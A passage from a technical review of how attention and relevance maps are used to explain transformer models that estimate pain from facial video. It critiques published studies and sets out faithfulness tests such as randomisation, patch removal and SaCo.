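Even at the highest temperature, the model misclassified more than a quarter of the clips. Gkikas and Tsiknakis attribute the better result at this level to clearer facial expressions, but that explanation fits the mild-pain result less well. An earlier system based on measured facial movements, which they list for comparison, scored 53.30 percent on mild pain and 72.40 percent on very severe pain. The transformer's lead was nearly 13 points on mild pain, where faces show the least, and less than one point on very severe pain, where they show the most. This raises the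 question of whether the transformer uses something other than expression.

Other models have since done better on very severe pain. *PainFormer* (2025), also a transformer, reached 76.55 percent from video. It also compares video-based models, whose accuracy ranged from 61.70 to 88.10 percent. The top result came from a network that also estimated heart rate from the video. A random forest, a much simpler method, reached 76.60 percent from facial landmarks and head pose, so good accuracy on this dataset doesn't require a model that needs a heat map to explain it.

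Gkikas and Tsiknakis also tested 35 frames instead of 138, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points on any task. Neighbouring frames evidently carry much the same information, so the map of a single frame explains only a small part of a clip's score.

### What the maps showed

Gkikas and Tsiknakis report that the model at first attended to "arbitrary" areas. As the pain progressed, the highlights became more precise and moved to the regions that showed it. They found no universal expression exclusive to pain, but they noticed a tendency toward the mouth and eyes.

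This is a modest reading, and the remark about universal expressions is more cautious than most claims later papers make about their maps. But the reading is based on example pictures. The paper doesn't report how many clips showed the tendency or whether the model had classified the pictured clips correctly.

A bigger gap is that the paper doesn't name the output that the maps explain. The frame encoder produces no pain score, only 192 numbers that the temporal module later turns into scores. The maps would be about pain only if the gradients started at the clip's pain score and ran back through the temporal module into each frame. The gradients could instead have started at one of the encoder's 192 outputs, or at the face-recognition classes from its earlier training. The paper also doesn't specify which of the five tasks the mapped model had learned.

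Starting at the pain score is awkward with the CVPR version, because relevance would have to pass back through cross-attention, for which that version has no rule. Deep-learning software can compute gradients through any layer, so someone repeating the work could instead use the ICCV version, take the gradient of the clip's pain score with respect to the frame encoder's attention weights, and build an ordinary map for each frame.

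Gkikas and Tsiknakis publish no map of the temporal module, so a reader can't tell which moments of a clip mattered. Such a map would be simple to summarise in principle, because each frame occupies 192 positions in the long list and adding up the relevance over those positions would give one number per frame. The paper also reports no faithfulness test, such as hiding the mouth to see whether the pain score falls.

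The change from arbitrary to precise areas may occur because the model has little to use while the face is still at rest, rather than because it gradually finds the pain. A map of very weak relevance can look random. Whether a reader can see that the relevance is weak depends on the colour scale, which the paper doesn't describe.

According to *Multimodal automatic assessment of acute pain through facial videos and heart rate* (Gkikas, Tachos and colleagues, 2024), each 5.5-second clip begins one second after the plate reaches its target temperature. The plate holds that temperature for four seconds, so it starts to cool about three seconds into the clip. Expressions can lag behind the heat, so faces may still be most expressive near the end. But "as the pain progresses" would then describe the face, and checking it would require coding the expression frame by frame, which neither paper reports.

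### What other studies called attention maps

Most later papers on pain video use the term "attention map", but its meaning varies between them. Gkikas and colleagues describe theirs as based on the weights of the frame encoder's last fully connected layer, but give no formula. Their design was otherwise the most informative of the group, because they mapped the same frames after each of three training stages: face recognition on VGGFace2, emotion recognition, and training on BioVid. Adding the emotion training raised accuracy on very severe pain from 72.56 to 74.25 percent in otherwise similar runs. A longer run with further changes reached 77.10 percent.

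The maps already highlighted the cheeks, mouth, chin and nose after the face recognition stage. Later training stages narrowed the highlights but left them in the same places. Gkikas and colleagues interpret the narrowing as growing focus on the critical areas, and it may well reflect something the model learned about pain. The location of the highlights can't reflect this, because the same areas were already bright when the network had only learned to recognise people. This also matters for the maps of Gkikas and Tsiknakis, whose encoder has a similar design and was first trained on the same face dataset. Without a map from before the pain training, nobody can tell how much of that encoder's tendency to highlight the mouth and eyes was already present.

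The maps in *Dual-stream transformer approach for pain assessment using visual-physiological data modeling* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) are even further removed from the pain decision. They show attention in the final block of the video encoder, a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of its input, in this case 90 percent of each video sample. This training uses no pain labels, and the classifier that does use them comes afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues compare maps for one volunteer at three pain levels and show examples from six others. They report that attention often falls on the eyes, forehead and mouth, and take its shifts between pain levels as confirmation that the model is sensitive to facial cues. The shifts show that the encoder responds to differences between the images, but not whether the classifier used those differences.

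Fiorentini, Onal Ertugrul and Salah (2022), in *Fully-attentive and interpretable*, trained a standard vision transformer on the UNBC-McMaster recordings to separate frames with a PSPI of 0 from all others. To help the model distinguish a blink from eyes closed in pain, they arranged four successive frames in a two-by-two grid and gave the model the grid as one image. If the grid fills the usual 224 by 224 pixels, each face gets 49 patches, a quarter of the normal number. The grid model reached an F1 score of 0.55 on patients left out of training. F1 combines the share of pain images the model finds with the share of its pain labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

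They then examined a single correctly classified sample, in which the PSPI jumps from 0 in the first frame to 10 in the other three. They described four of the last layer's 12 attention heads. One roughly covered the closed eyes, one the lowered brow, one the tightened muscles around the eyes, and one most of the face. When they combined the last layer's heads by taking the maximum, the strongest values were on the forehead and cheek. A version of rollout that also uses maximum values highlighted the inner brow, the corner of the lips and the cheek.

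Fiorentini and colleagues conclude that the model "effectively detects pain from actions of relevant facial regions". One sample is weak evidence for that, and its two maps partly disagree. The researchers prefer the rollout map because it follows information through all the layers, which is reasonable, but neither map is specific to the "pain" class.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness, Generalizability, and Explainability of Video Swin Transformers*, Rau averaged the attention heat maps of 100 images that the model had correctly classified as pain. The average was high around the eyes and nose, which Rau takes as validation of the model's effectiveness and explainability. An average of 100 maps is much harder to cherry-pick than a single example. However, all 100 images showed pain, so readers can't compare the result with an average for images without pain. If that average also peaked at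 the eyes and nose, the map would describe how the model handles faces in general.

Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks, does start from a chosen class, and weights the network's internal feature maps by how strongly the class score depends on them. In *Automated Facial Pain Assessment Using Dual-Attention CNN*, Sankoh, Raza and colleagues (2026) applied it to a network that classifies still images of 64 by 64 pixels into five pain levels with 90.19 percent accuracy. That figure isn't comparable with the others here because they describe their 5,840 BioVid images as carrying PSPI scores, whereas the studies above label BioVid by the temperature of the plate.

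Sankoh and colleagues show example images in which the mouth, eyes and forehead stand out, which they say confirm a clinically consistent focus. They call another network, whose maps are more spread out, less interpretable than theirs. This treats plausibility as a measure of quality, but a spread-out map could be accurate for a model that uses the whole face. The resolution is also low, because the network's last feature maps measure 8 by 8, so a Grad-CAM map made from them has only 64 cells for the whole image.

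| Study | Method | Specific to a class? | Material shown | Comparison made | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gkikas and Tsiknakis | Chefer method, CVPR version | Can be, but output not stated | Example clips, not counted | Early and late frames | Tendency toward mouth and eyes, no universal expression |
| Fiorentini and colleagues | Maximum rollout and last-layer attention | No | One sample of four frames | Two ways of combining attention | Model detects pain from relevant regions |
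| Rau | Averaged attention heat map | Not stated | 100 correctly detected pain images | None | Focus on eyes and nose |
| Gkikas and colleagues | Weights of the last fully connected layer | No pain class stated | Example frame sequence | Three stages of training | Focus on cheeks, mouth, chin and nose sharpens |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Attention in the encoder's final block | No | One person at three levels, six others | Pain levels within one person | Focus on eyes, forehead and mouth |
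| Sankoh and colleagues | Grad-CAM and saliency maps | Yes, but class not stated | Example still images | Another network's maps | Clinically consistent focus |

None of the six studies reports hiding part of a face and measuring how the output changed. Their claims about relevant regions therefore depend on the regions seeming plausible, which is a weak test. Together, the studies name the forehead, brow, eyes, nose, cheeks, mouth and chin. These make up nearly all of a video cropped to the face, so almost any bright patch would fall on a region that at least one study has called relevant to pain.

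Another way to find out where a face carries information about the label is to train on parts of it. In *ReFace*, Gkikas and colleagues trained models on the whole face, on halves and on quarters. On the 12 test participants of AI4Pain, the bottom-left quarter of the image alone gave 55.67 percent accuracy over three classes, and all four quarters together gave 56.00 percent. The undivided face gave 49.67 percent at the same frame rate and 54.00 percent at its best setting. With so few people, the differences may be mostly noise, and on the validation data the top-left quarter did slightly better than the bottom-left. Still, one quarter of the face seems to be nearly as useful for this task as all four.

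These experiments show what a model can learn from one region, but not which regions a model trained on the whole face uses. If they find that several regions carry much the same information, a map that highlights the mouth doesn't imply that the eyes held nothing useful. The model may rely on one of several equally useful cues, and a second training run might produce a model that relies on another.

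### Choosing the output and the part of the model

Mapping a pain clip requires several decisions that mapping a photograph of a dog doesn't. The first is which output to explain, because everything else in the map depends on it. A two-class model's prediction depends on how its two scores compare, so a natural target is the "pain" score minus the "no pain" score. If a slightly higher attention weight on the nose would raise both scores equally, the effects cancel and the nose stays dark on the map.

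With five pain levels, the developer also has to choose which levels to compare. The regions that separate very severe pain from no pain may differ from those that separate it from severe pain. A nurse deciding whether to give more medication may care about the difference between severe and very severe pain, but published examples tend to show faces with the most obvious pain.

The part of the model being mapped matters as much. A map of the frame encoder can show where in the face the information came from, and a map of the temporal module can show when. Neither replaces the other, because a frame can have a vivid map even if the temporal module hardly used it. Temporal maps also have problems of their own. Gkikas and colleagues mapped their temporal module and got a tartan-like grid of stripes, which they suggest may come from the way the module encodes position. Gkikas and Tsiknakis used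 the same kind of encoding, so a temporal map of their model might show similar stripes. One way to test whether the encoding causes the stripes would be to run the module on shuffled frames and see whether they stay in place.

Some designs produce attention maps that do not correspond to places on the face. *Twins-PainViT* (Gkikas and Tsiknakis, 2024) combines facial video with measurements of blood oxygen in the brain. A first network turns each kind of data into a list of numbers, software draws the lists as curves in a single picture, and a second network classifies the picture. The attention maps highlight stretches of these curves, so they can show whether the second network relies on the video or on the brain signal.

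### Choosing frames and averaging over clips

A BioVid clip has 138 frames, and most papers have room for five or six. A developer who picks them by eye will probably favour strong expressions and tidy maps. A fixed rule avoids this. For instance, taking every 23rd frame gives six frames spread evenly over the clip. Automatic selection can also introduce bias. Nguyen and colleagues keep the frames in which facial landmarks have moved most, which makes sense for classification, but maps from these frames will show moving faces more often than the original video does.

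Nguyen and colleagues observe that expressions in these datasets are often subtle and that very few samples are unambiguous, so a representative set of maps would cover people who barely react, clips without pain, and clips the model got wrong. False alarms are especially useful because the map of a calm face that the model classed as painful may point to a cue unrelated to pain.

Maps can be averaged over many clips only if each patch covers the same part of every face, which alignment ensures. But alignment also removes some information. Gkikas and colleagues dropped it from their model because it reduced visible head movement, which is itself a reaction to pain. A developer can preserve head movement in the model's input and still average the maps by running the model on the original frames and aligning only the finished maps.

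Averages can also create a pattern that no single clip has. If half the clips have a relevance of 0.8 at the eyes and 0 at the mouth, and the other half have the reverse, the average is 0.4 at both. A reader would conclude that the model combines the eyes and the mouth, when it used only one of them in each clip. Reporting the number of clips in which each region had the highest relevance would reveal the difference. The same count for clips without pain would supply the comparison missing from Rau's average.

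### Choosing the colour scale

Software usually turns relevance into colour by rescaling the numbers so that the highest becomes 1 and gets the brightest colour. It can rescale each frame separately or the whole clip at once, and this choice can make the same numbers look very different. This invented example compares an early frame, in which the face is at rest, with a late frame, in which it shows pain. Each scaled value is the relevance divided by the highest relevance in the frame or in the clip.

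| Region | Relevance, early | Relevance, late | Scaled per frame, early | Scaled per frame, late | Scaled per clip, early | Scaled per clip, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.002 | 0.200 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Eyes | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Hair | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When each frame is scaled separately, the hair is the brightest region in the early frame and looks as important there as the mouth does in the late frame, although its relevance is 50 times lower. In the late frame the hair is dark and the mouth is bright, even though the hair's relevance has not changed. A viewer would think the model started with an arbitrary area and then moved to the right one, much as Gkikas and Tsiknakis describe. When the whole clip shares one scale, the early frame is almost completely dark, which correctly suggests that it contributed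 little.

Scaling per clip only makes sense if the maps of all frames start from the same output, such as the pain score of the whole clip. If the developer maps each frame separately from an output of the frame encoder, the numbers in different frames have no common unit. A single extreme frame can also make the rest of the clip look empty. Printing the highest relevance under each frame solves this, because readers can then see both the pattern within a frame and its strength.

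Cutting off low values also changes the impression a map gives. Fiorentini and colleagues display some of their maps with a colour range that runs only from 0.7 to 1. In the late frame above, that range would leave the mouth bright but give the eyes, at 0.50, the same colour as the hair. This would make the model's use of the face look more precise than it was. Comparing a painful clip with a painless one would require the same cut-off, in the original units, for both.

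## Testing whether the map shows what the model used

None of the six pain-video studies hid part of a face to see whether the output changed, so it is still unknown whether their maps show what the models used. Some checks for faithfulness take minutes but can only show that a map is unfaithful. Others measure how faithful a map is, but researchers still disagree about how to run them.

### Asking for the other class

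The quickest check is to make one map for "pain" and another for "no pain". If the two look alike, they show how the model processes this face in general, not why it produced one answer rather than the other. Rollout and raw attention always fail this check because neither uses the class. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) uses a gradient-weighted form of rollout for this reason.

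*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) gives an example of a passing result. Its method, BiCAM, keeps negative values. In a photograph with an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" marks the elephant as evidence for that class and the zebra as evidence against it. The map for "zebra" reverses the two.

Class-specific maps help most when a picture contains evidence for several answers. Su and Luo removed patches one at a time and scored each method by how much longer the model held up when the least important patches were removed first. On ImageNet, an LRP-based method scored 0.34 and rollout scored 0.27. On photographs with objects of two classes, the LRP-based method scored 0.40 and rollout scored 0.15. A face with a tight brow and a relaxed mouth may be more like the two-class photographs.

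Passing this check is not very informative for some pain models. If a developer explains the "pain" score minus the "no pain" score, switching to the other class only reverses the sign of every gradient, so a signed map becomes its own negative regardless of what the model has learned. The check is more informative with five pain levels, because the maps for "severe" and "very severe" may not differ.

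### Randomising the weights

Another check replaces the trained weights with random numbers and makes the map again. The randomized model has learned nothing about pain, so if its map still highlights the eyes and mouth, that pattern must come from something else, such as strong edges in the image. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced such checks in 2018. They showed that saliency methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters or to the labels, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) recounts.

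The usual procedure starts at the output and randomises one more layer at each step. Kataria, Ghosh and colleagues (*When, Where, and Why*, 2026) applied it to a language model that answers questions about videos of faces, such as which emotion a person shows. They scored each frame's importance to an answer, then randomised the language layers from the top down. The rank correlation with the original frame scores fell from 1 to between −0.12 and −0.22, so the scores depended on what the model had learned.

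That result covers when the evidence occurred, but not where on the face it was. Kataria and colleagues made their face maps with rollout in the vision encoder. The encoder runs before the language layers, so randomising those layers could not have changed its attention.

The same mistake is easy to make with pain models that have a frame encoder and a temporal module. Randomising the temporal module doesn't change a rollout map of the encoder, so the test has to randomise the encoder's weights too. A Chefer map that starts from the clip's pain score should change when the temporal module is randomised, because its gradients pass through that module. A milder check restores the weights from before the pain training instead of randomising them. Gkikas and colleagues in effect did this when they compared maps from three training stages.

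Passing the randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the model's weights. A map could change completely when the weights are randomised and still point to the wrong region in the trained model.

### Hiding regions and measuring the output

Perturbation tests match the definition of faithfulness most closely. The tester hides the patches with the highest relevance and measures how far the pain score falls. The map fails if hiding the same number of random patches lowers the score at least as much.

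Hiding any patch changes the input, so the comparison with random patches matters. A two-class pain model must also assign a class to a blank image. If that class is "no pain", hiding enough of any face will lower the pain score, and every map will seem faithful. The test should therefore also include clips that the model classes as painless, with maps and scores for "no pain".

The choice of output to record also matters. Accuracy changes only when a clip's predicted class changes, and a probability close to 1 may hardly move when the tester removes evidence. Kataria and colleagues avoid both problems by using a margin, which is the score for one answer minus the highest score among the other answers.

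A harder problem is that the model never saw a face with a black square over the mouth during training, so its output may fall because the square is unfamiliar, even if the mouth didn't matter. Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the fill used to replace removed patches affects the result, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches from most to least relevant and recorded the area under the model's confidence curve. A lower area means a more faithful map.

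| Order of removal | Black fill | Darkest value in the image | White fill | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black fill, the best map beat random removal by less than 0.01, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. The black and white fill values lay outside the range of the real scans. Attention masking stops the other tokens from using the patch, so it needs no fill value. With masking, the gap between the best maps and random removal grew to 0.176.

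Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking. This seems right for a standard vision transformer, although a model trained on complete images has not been trained on missing patches either. Their model classified only 57 percent of the 116 test cases correctly. They argue that this does not matter much, since a map can be faithful to a poor model, but they leave open whether the methods would rank the same way on a better one.

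They also tried to find out why gradient methods do well. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. The same averaging raised the area for gradient attention rollout, which resembles the simpler Chefer version, from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with plain rollout at 0.413. Much of the gradient methods' advantage seems to come from using class-specific information.

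The choice of fill for hidden areas can reverse a ranking of networks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compares four kinds of network that sort defects on silicon wafers. When hidden areas were set to zero, a small vision transformer explained by rollout had an area of 0.211, against 0.432 to 0.525 for three other networks explained by Grad-CAM. When hidden areas were blurred instead, the order of the networks reversed. The paper concludes that faithfulness is a property of the model, the explanation method and the perturbation method combined. A report that a map "passed a deletion test" is therefore incomplete unless it also states how the hidden areas were filled.

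Adding patches back to an empty image can give a different answer from removing them. In Barekatain and Glocker's tests on blood cell images with a standard vision transformer, Grad-CAM did worse than gradient attention rollout when patches were removed (an area of 0.60 against 0.42), but the two tied at 0.44 when patches were added back. Grad-CAM did better in a transformer trained with a method called DINO, but the results for the standard transformer don't support Barekatain and Glocker's conclusion that Grad-CAM is consistently better.

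A more natural way to remove evidence is to edit the image. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to remove a finding, such as fluid, from the region that experts had marked. They included a case only if the model had answered correctly, changed its answer after this edit, and kept its original answer after an edit to the rest of the image. This left 3,940 cases across six models in which the region that mattered was known.

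None of the 11 existing methods tested found that region reliably. On one of the three datasets, the existing method with the best overlap marked boxes that contained 99.9 percent of the expert region on average, but about 60 percent of the marked area lay outside it. Rollout's boxes overlapped the region by less than 3 percent. The models tested were language models that answer questions about images, so the figures don't transfer directly to a pain classifier. The same procedure could be used on a pain classifier if an image editor can relax a lowered brow without changing anything else about the face.

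### Random maps and a fixed map of the centre

A relevance map's test score means little unless it is compared with the score of a map that contains no information about the model. This baseline is a random map for perturbation tests, and a fixed blob in the centre of the image for tests of whether the bright area falls in the right place.

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with 14 established methods on 10 kinds of network and measured, among other things, how well each map overlapped the object in the picture. The central blob, which is the same for every picture, had the best average precision and the best overlap. Objects in ImageNet are usually large and central. Faces in aligned pain video are too, so a fixed central blob would appear to focus on the face in every clip.

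For pain classifiers, a stricter baseline would be the average relevance map over clips of other people. If a clip's own map predicts how hiding regions changes the model's output no better than this average does, it provides no information specific to that clip.

Nishankar and colleagues also found that Faithfulness Correlation, a common faithfulness score, barely distinguished between the methods. It correlates the relevance of hidden regions with the change in the model's output. Average scores across 118 combinations of model and method ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for single images typically varied by about 0.23. Their explanation is that modern transformers handle missing patches so well that hiding an important region barely changes the output.

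Pain models may have the same problem, since a single quarter of the face did well in the *ReFace* experiments. A small drop can therefore mean either that the map is wrong or that the model can also use a cue in another region.

Shapley values handle redundant cues better. To compute them, a tester adds regions to an empty image in many random orders and averages how much each region changes the output. In the earlier PSPI example, where cheek raising and eyelid tightening are both at 4, whichever is added first raises the score by 4 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 2 instead of 0.

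Nishankar and colleagues estimated Shapley values for 50 pictures, using 64 random orders for each. On a Swin transformer, the rank correlation with these values was 0.53 for HiLRP, 0.52 for Grad-CAM and 0.19 for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. The difference between HiLRP and Grad-CAM is within the noise. Shapley values still depend on what fills the empty regions, so the problem of unnatural inputs remains.

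### When a token no longer stands for its patch

Most relevance maps show each token's score on the patch where that token started. But attention mixes information between tokens, so deep in the network, much of the content of the cheek's token may come from the mouth.

Suppose the cheek's token picks up information about the mouth in layer 3, and the class token takes information from the cheek's token in layer 12. An attention map of layer 12 then highlights the cheek, even though hiding the mouth in the video would lower the pain score and hiding the cheek might not change it. The Chefer method is designed to trace such paths back to the mouth, but maps of a single late layer, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, are not.

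Nobody seems to have measured this mixing in a pain model. Rollout assumes that a token keeps half of its content at each layer. On that assumption, only 1/4,096 of its original content would stay in place through all 12 layers, but real tokens may keep much more.

The closest evidence from face video concerns RhythmFormer, a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from slight changes in skin colour. In each layer, a region can attend only to the 40 regions that match it best, out of several hundred. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (Chen and Nordling, 2026) applied rollout to the model's six layers and found that rollout restored every link between places on the face that a layer had excluded. Restored links made up about 48 percent of the weight that rollout assigned between different places.

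Chen and Nordling call this leakage, because it spreads the map over regions the model had ignored. A restored link is not necessarily an error, since information can travel from one region to another through a third, but rollout cannot measure how much information took that route.

A perturbation test should therefore hide a patch in the video itself or mask it in every layer. By a late layer, the patch's token also holds information from other patches, so removing the token only there shows little about the original patch.

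### How SaCo works

Older perturbation tests remove patches cumulatively, first the top tenth, then the top two tenths, and so on. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, show how this hides the differences between maps. They removed patches from a photograph of a linnet, a small bird, in the order given by three maps, one of them random. With every map, the model's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once the top 30 percent of patches were gone, and it stayed there. Removing the lower-ranked patches could no longer show any effect because the image was already too badly damaged.

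In their larger experiments, random maps did about as well on these older measures as established methods, and sometimes better. They outscored the CVPR version of Chefer's method, among others. Integrated gradients ranked highest on three measures that remove the most relevant pixels first, and lowest on one that removes the least relevant pixels first.

Wu and colleagues proposed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) instead. The tester sorts the pixels by relevance, splits them into equal-sized groups and adds up the relevance in each group. The tester then hides one group at a time by filling it with the image's mean colour, records how far the model's confidence drops, and restores the group before hiding the next.

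SaCo then compares every pair of groups. If hiding the more relevant group caused at least as large a drop as hiding the other, SaCo counts the difference in their relevance as positive, and otherwise as negative. The score is the sum of these signed differences divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose the groups cover the mouth, the eyes and the forehead, with relevances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Hiding each one lowers the model's confidence by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.02 respectively.

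| Pair | Difference in relevance | Drops in confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth and eyes | 0.3 | 0.10 and 0.20 | −0.3 |
| Mouth and forehead | 0.5 | 0.10 and 0.02 | +0.5 |
| Eyes and forehead | 0.2 | 0.20 and 0.02 | +0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.4 and their absolute values to 1.0, so SaCo is 0.4. The score is below 1 because the mouth has a much higher relevance value than the eyes in the map, although the eyes mattered more. If the values had been almost equal, at 0.46 for the mouth and 0.44 for the eyes, the same mistake would have lowered the score only to 0.94.

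SaCo uses only the order of the drops, not their size. If hiding the eyes had lowered confidence by 0.101, barely more than the mouth's 0.10, the score would still be 0.4. SaCo also ignores pairs of groups with equal relevance, so the Chefer method doesn't lose points for giving 0 both to a blank wall and to a region that counts against pain.

Spare cues are a problem for SaCo too, because it would give a lower score to a map that correctly highlighted both the cheeks and the eyelids in the PSPI example.

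### SaCo results on ImageNet

Wu and colleagues scored ten methods on three standard vision transformers. The table gives the ImageNet results for the methods most relevant to pain video, with the pixels divided into 5, 10 or 20 groups.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer method, ICCV version | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Chefer method, CVPR version | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
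| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Ali and colleagues' conserving LRP | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Random maps scored close to 0, as expected, since a score of 0 means that half the comparisons, weighted by the difference in relevance, came out in the right order. The ICCV version's SaCo of 0.46 corresponds to about 73 percent, and the score for raw attention to 59 percent. The ICCV version is therefore clearly better than guessing, but it still gets more than a quarter of the weighted comparisons wrong.

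The simpler ICCV version scores higher than the CVPR version at every setting, although the two scored about the same in the original ImageNet tests. This is another reason for someone starting today to choose it. All the scores in the upper four rows fall as the groups get smaller, so the maps are more trustworthy about large areas than about small ones. On a face, a claim about "the upper half" is better supported than one about the inner end of an eyebrow.

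Gradients account for most of the gain. Attention from the last layer alone scored 0.18 with ten groups. Combining all layers raised this to 0.25, while adding gradients to the last layer raised it to 0.38, and doing both gave 0.46.

Ali and colleagues designed their rules to conserve relevance, so that a map's values add up to the model's score. Yet their maps ranked regions hardly better than chance, as the bottom row shows. Nishankar and colleagues make conservation one of their main criteria for judging a map. Checking it can reveal a calculation error, but conservation evidently doesn't ensure that the right regions rank highest.

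### Faithful and plausible maps of the pulse

RhythmFormer is useful for comparing plausibility and faithfulness because the pulse shows only in skin, so relevance on hair or a wall can't point to a real pulse signal. Pain has no equivalent boundary. Chen and Nordling tested plausibility with skin coverage, the share of a map's relevance that falls on skin, and faithfulness with SaCo. Since RhythmFormer outputs a waveform rather than a class, they replaced the drop in confidence that SaCo normally uses with the average change in the waveform. A developer could adapt SaCo in the same way for a model that outputs a PSPI score.

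The June 2026 study used 141 clips of 12 people sitting still. Rollout had a median skin coverage of 0.57 and a median SaCo of 0.85. The best method, Beyond Intuition, which combines rollout with gradients and the size of the value vectors, had medians of 0.83 and 0.92. Raw attention also scored 0.85 on SaCo, far above its 0.18 on ImageNet, so scores from different models, outputs and numbers of groups evidently can't be compared.

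Beyond Intuition's map of one clip had a SaCo of −0.53, meaning that the regions the map rated highest tended to matter least to the model. The person in the clip rubbed an eye for 6 of the 160 frames. When Chen and Nordling replaced those frames with neighbouring ones, the score rose to 0.76. This is a single clip, but patients in pain also touch their faces, so a similar short movement could spoil the map of an entire pain clip.

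A larger study, *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (Chen and Nordling, 2026), followed in September. It trained a separate model for each of eight recording conditions and tested each model on 12 new people. The table shows some of their results for Beyond Intuition, with the seated recordings from the June study in the first row.

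| Condition | Average error (beats per minute) | Median skin coverage | Median SaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| June study, sitting still | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Sitting still, 200 lux | 1.96 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Sitting still, 40 lux | 6.2 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Turning the head, 200 lux | 12.9 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Cycling, 200 lux | 16.1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

On the exercise bike, the model was wrong by 16 beats per minute on average, yet the maps were still mostly on skin and still ranked regions well. Because a map can be faithful to an inaccurate model, a high SaCo for a pain map would not be evidence that the pain estimate is correct.

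The maps themselves failed in dim light. Raw attention kept a median SaCo of 0.74 on the same recordings, so a map could still capture how the model's output depended on regions. A method that does best in good light may therefore do worst in a darkened hospital room, and a developer would have to test it there.

Neither measure showed which clips the model got right. Chen and Nordling calculated 252 correlations within individual participants, and 186 were weaker than 0.10. When they pooled all clips from one condition, skin coverage and waveform quality had a correlation of −0.41, but it disappeared when they compared clips only within each person. Pain datasets also contain many clips from few people, so a pooled correlation between a map's score and the model's accuracy could come from differences between people.

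Two methods can also be similar on SaCo but not on skin coverage, so measuring one property does not replace measuring the other. Across clips, the SaCo scores of raw attention and rollout correlated at 0.97, but their skin coverage correlated at only 0.18.

### Hiding the key moment in a video

A video map can highlight the wrong frames as well as the wrong areas within a frame. Kataria and colleagues test for both errors. They blur the frame with the highest importance for an answer and check whether the model changes its answer. They do the same with random frames from the clip. Then they blur the 10 percent of patches with the most attention in the most important frame and compare the effect with blurring random areas of the same size.

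Blurring the key frame changed the model's answer 1.28 to 1.76 times as often as blurring a random frame. For patches, the ratio was 1.44 to 1.93. Ratios above 1 support the claim that the model needed the key frames and patches. But they don't show how often the answer changed. The ratio would be 1.5 if key and random blurring changed 3% and 2% of answers, or 60% and 40%. Random patches can also fall on the background, where blurring matters little, so part of the difference may come from comparing face with background. Choosing random patches only from within the face would make a harder comparison.

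Blurring one of the 138 frames in a BioVid clip would probably not change the model's output, even at a decisive moment, because neighbouring frames are so similar. A tester would have to blur a run of frames, perhaps half a second long, and compare the effect with that of blurring other runs of the same length.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Many of the pain studies present attention as if it explained the model's output. Researchers have disagreed about whether it does since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied text models and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but still gave nearly the same output. They found such weights for many texts. They argued that if attention explained the output, moving it to very different words should change the output. When it doesn't, they argued,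 the alternative weights are as plausible an explanation as the original ones.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They confirmed that such alternative weights exist for some text classifiers, and said this should concern anyone looking for the one true explanation. But when they gave the alternative weights to a separate, simpler network as a guide to which words mattered, it did worse than with the original weights. The original weights had therefore captured something real about the link between words and output.

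Later work narrowed the conditions under which Jain and Wallace's objection holds. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes extending the adversarial training from classification to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it failed to produce different attention weights. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), some models were trained with an added masked-word objective. In nearly every dataset, pushing attention away from the original weights changed these models' predictions more than it changed those of models without the objective. A plausible reason is that predicting a masked word forces each position to keep information about its own word. If so, the mixing of information across tokens is part of the cause of the original problem.

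The early experiments used recurrent networks with added attention, not vision transformers with 144 attention maps. In Wu and colleagues' scores for vision transformers, raw attention ranks regions better than chance, as Wiegreffe and Pinter would expect, but not nearly well enough to serve as the explanation, which was Jain and Wallace's point. A pain study that shows only last-layer attention uses one of the weaker methods available.

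### What impossibility results cover

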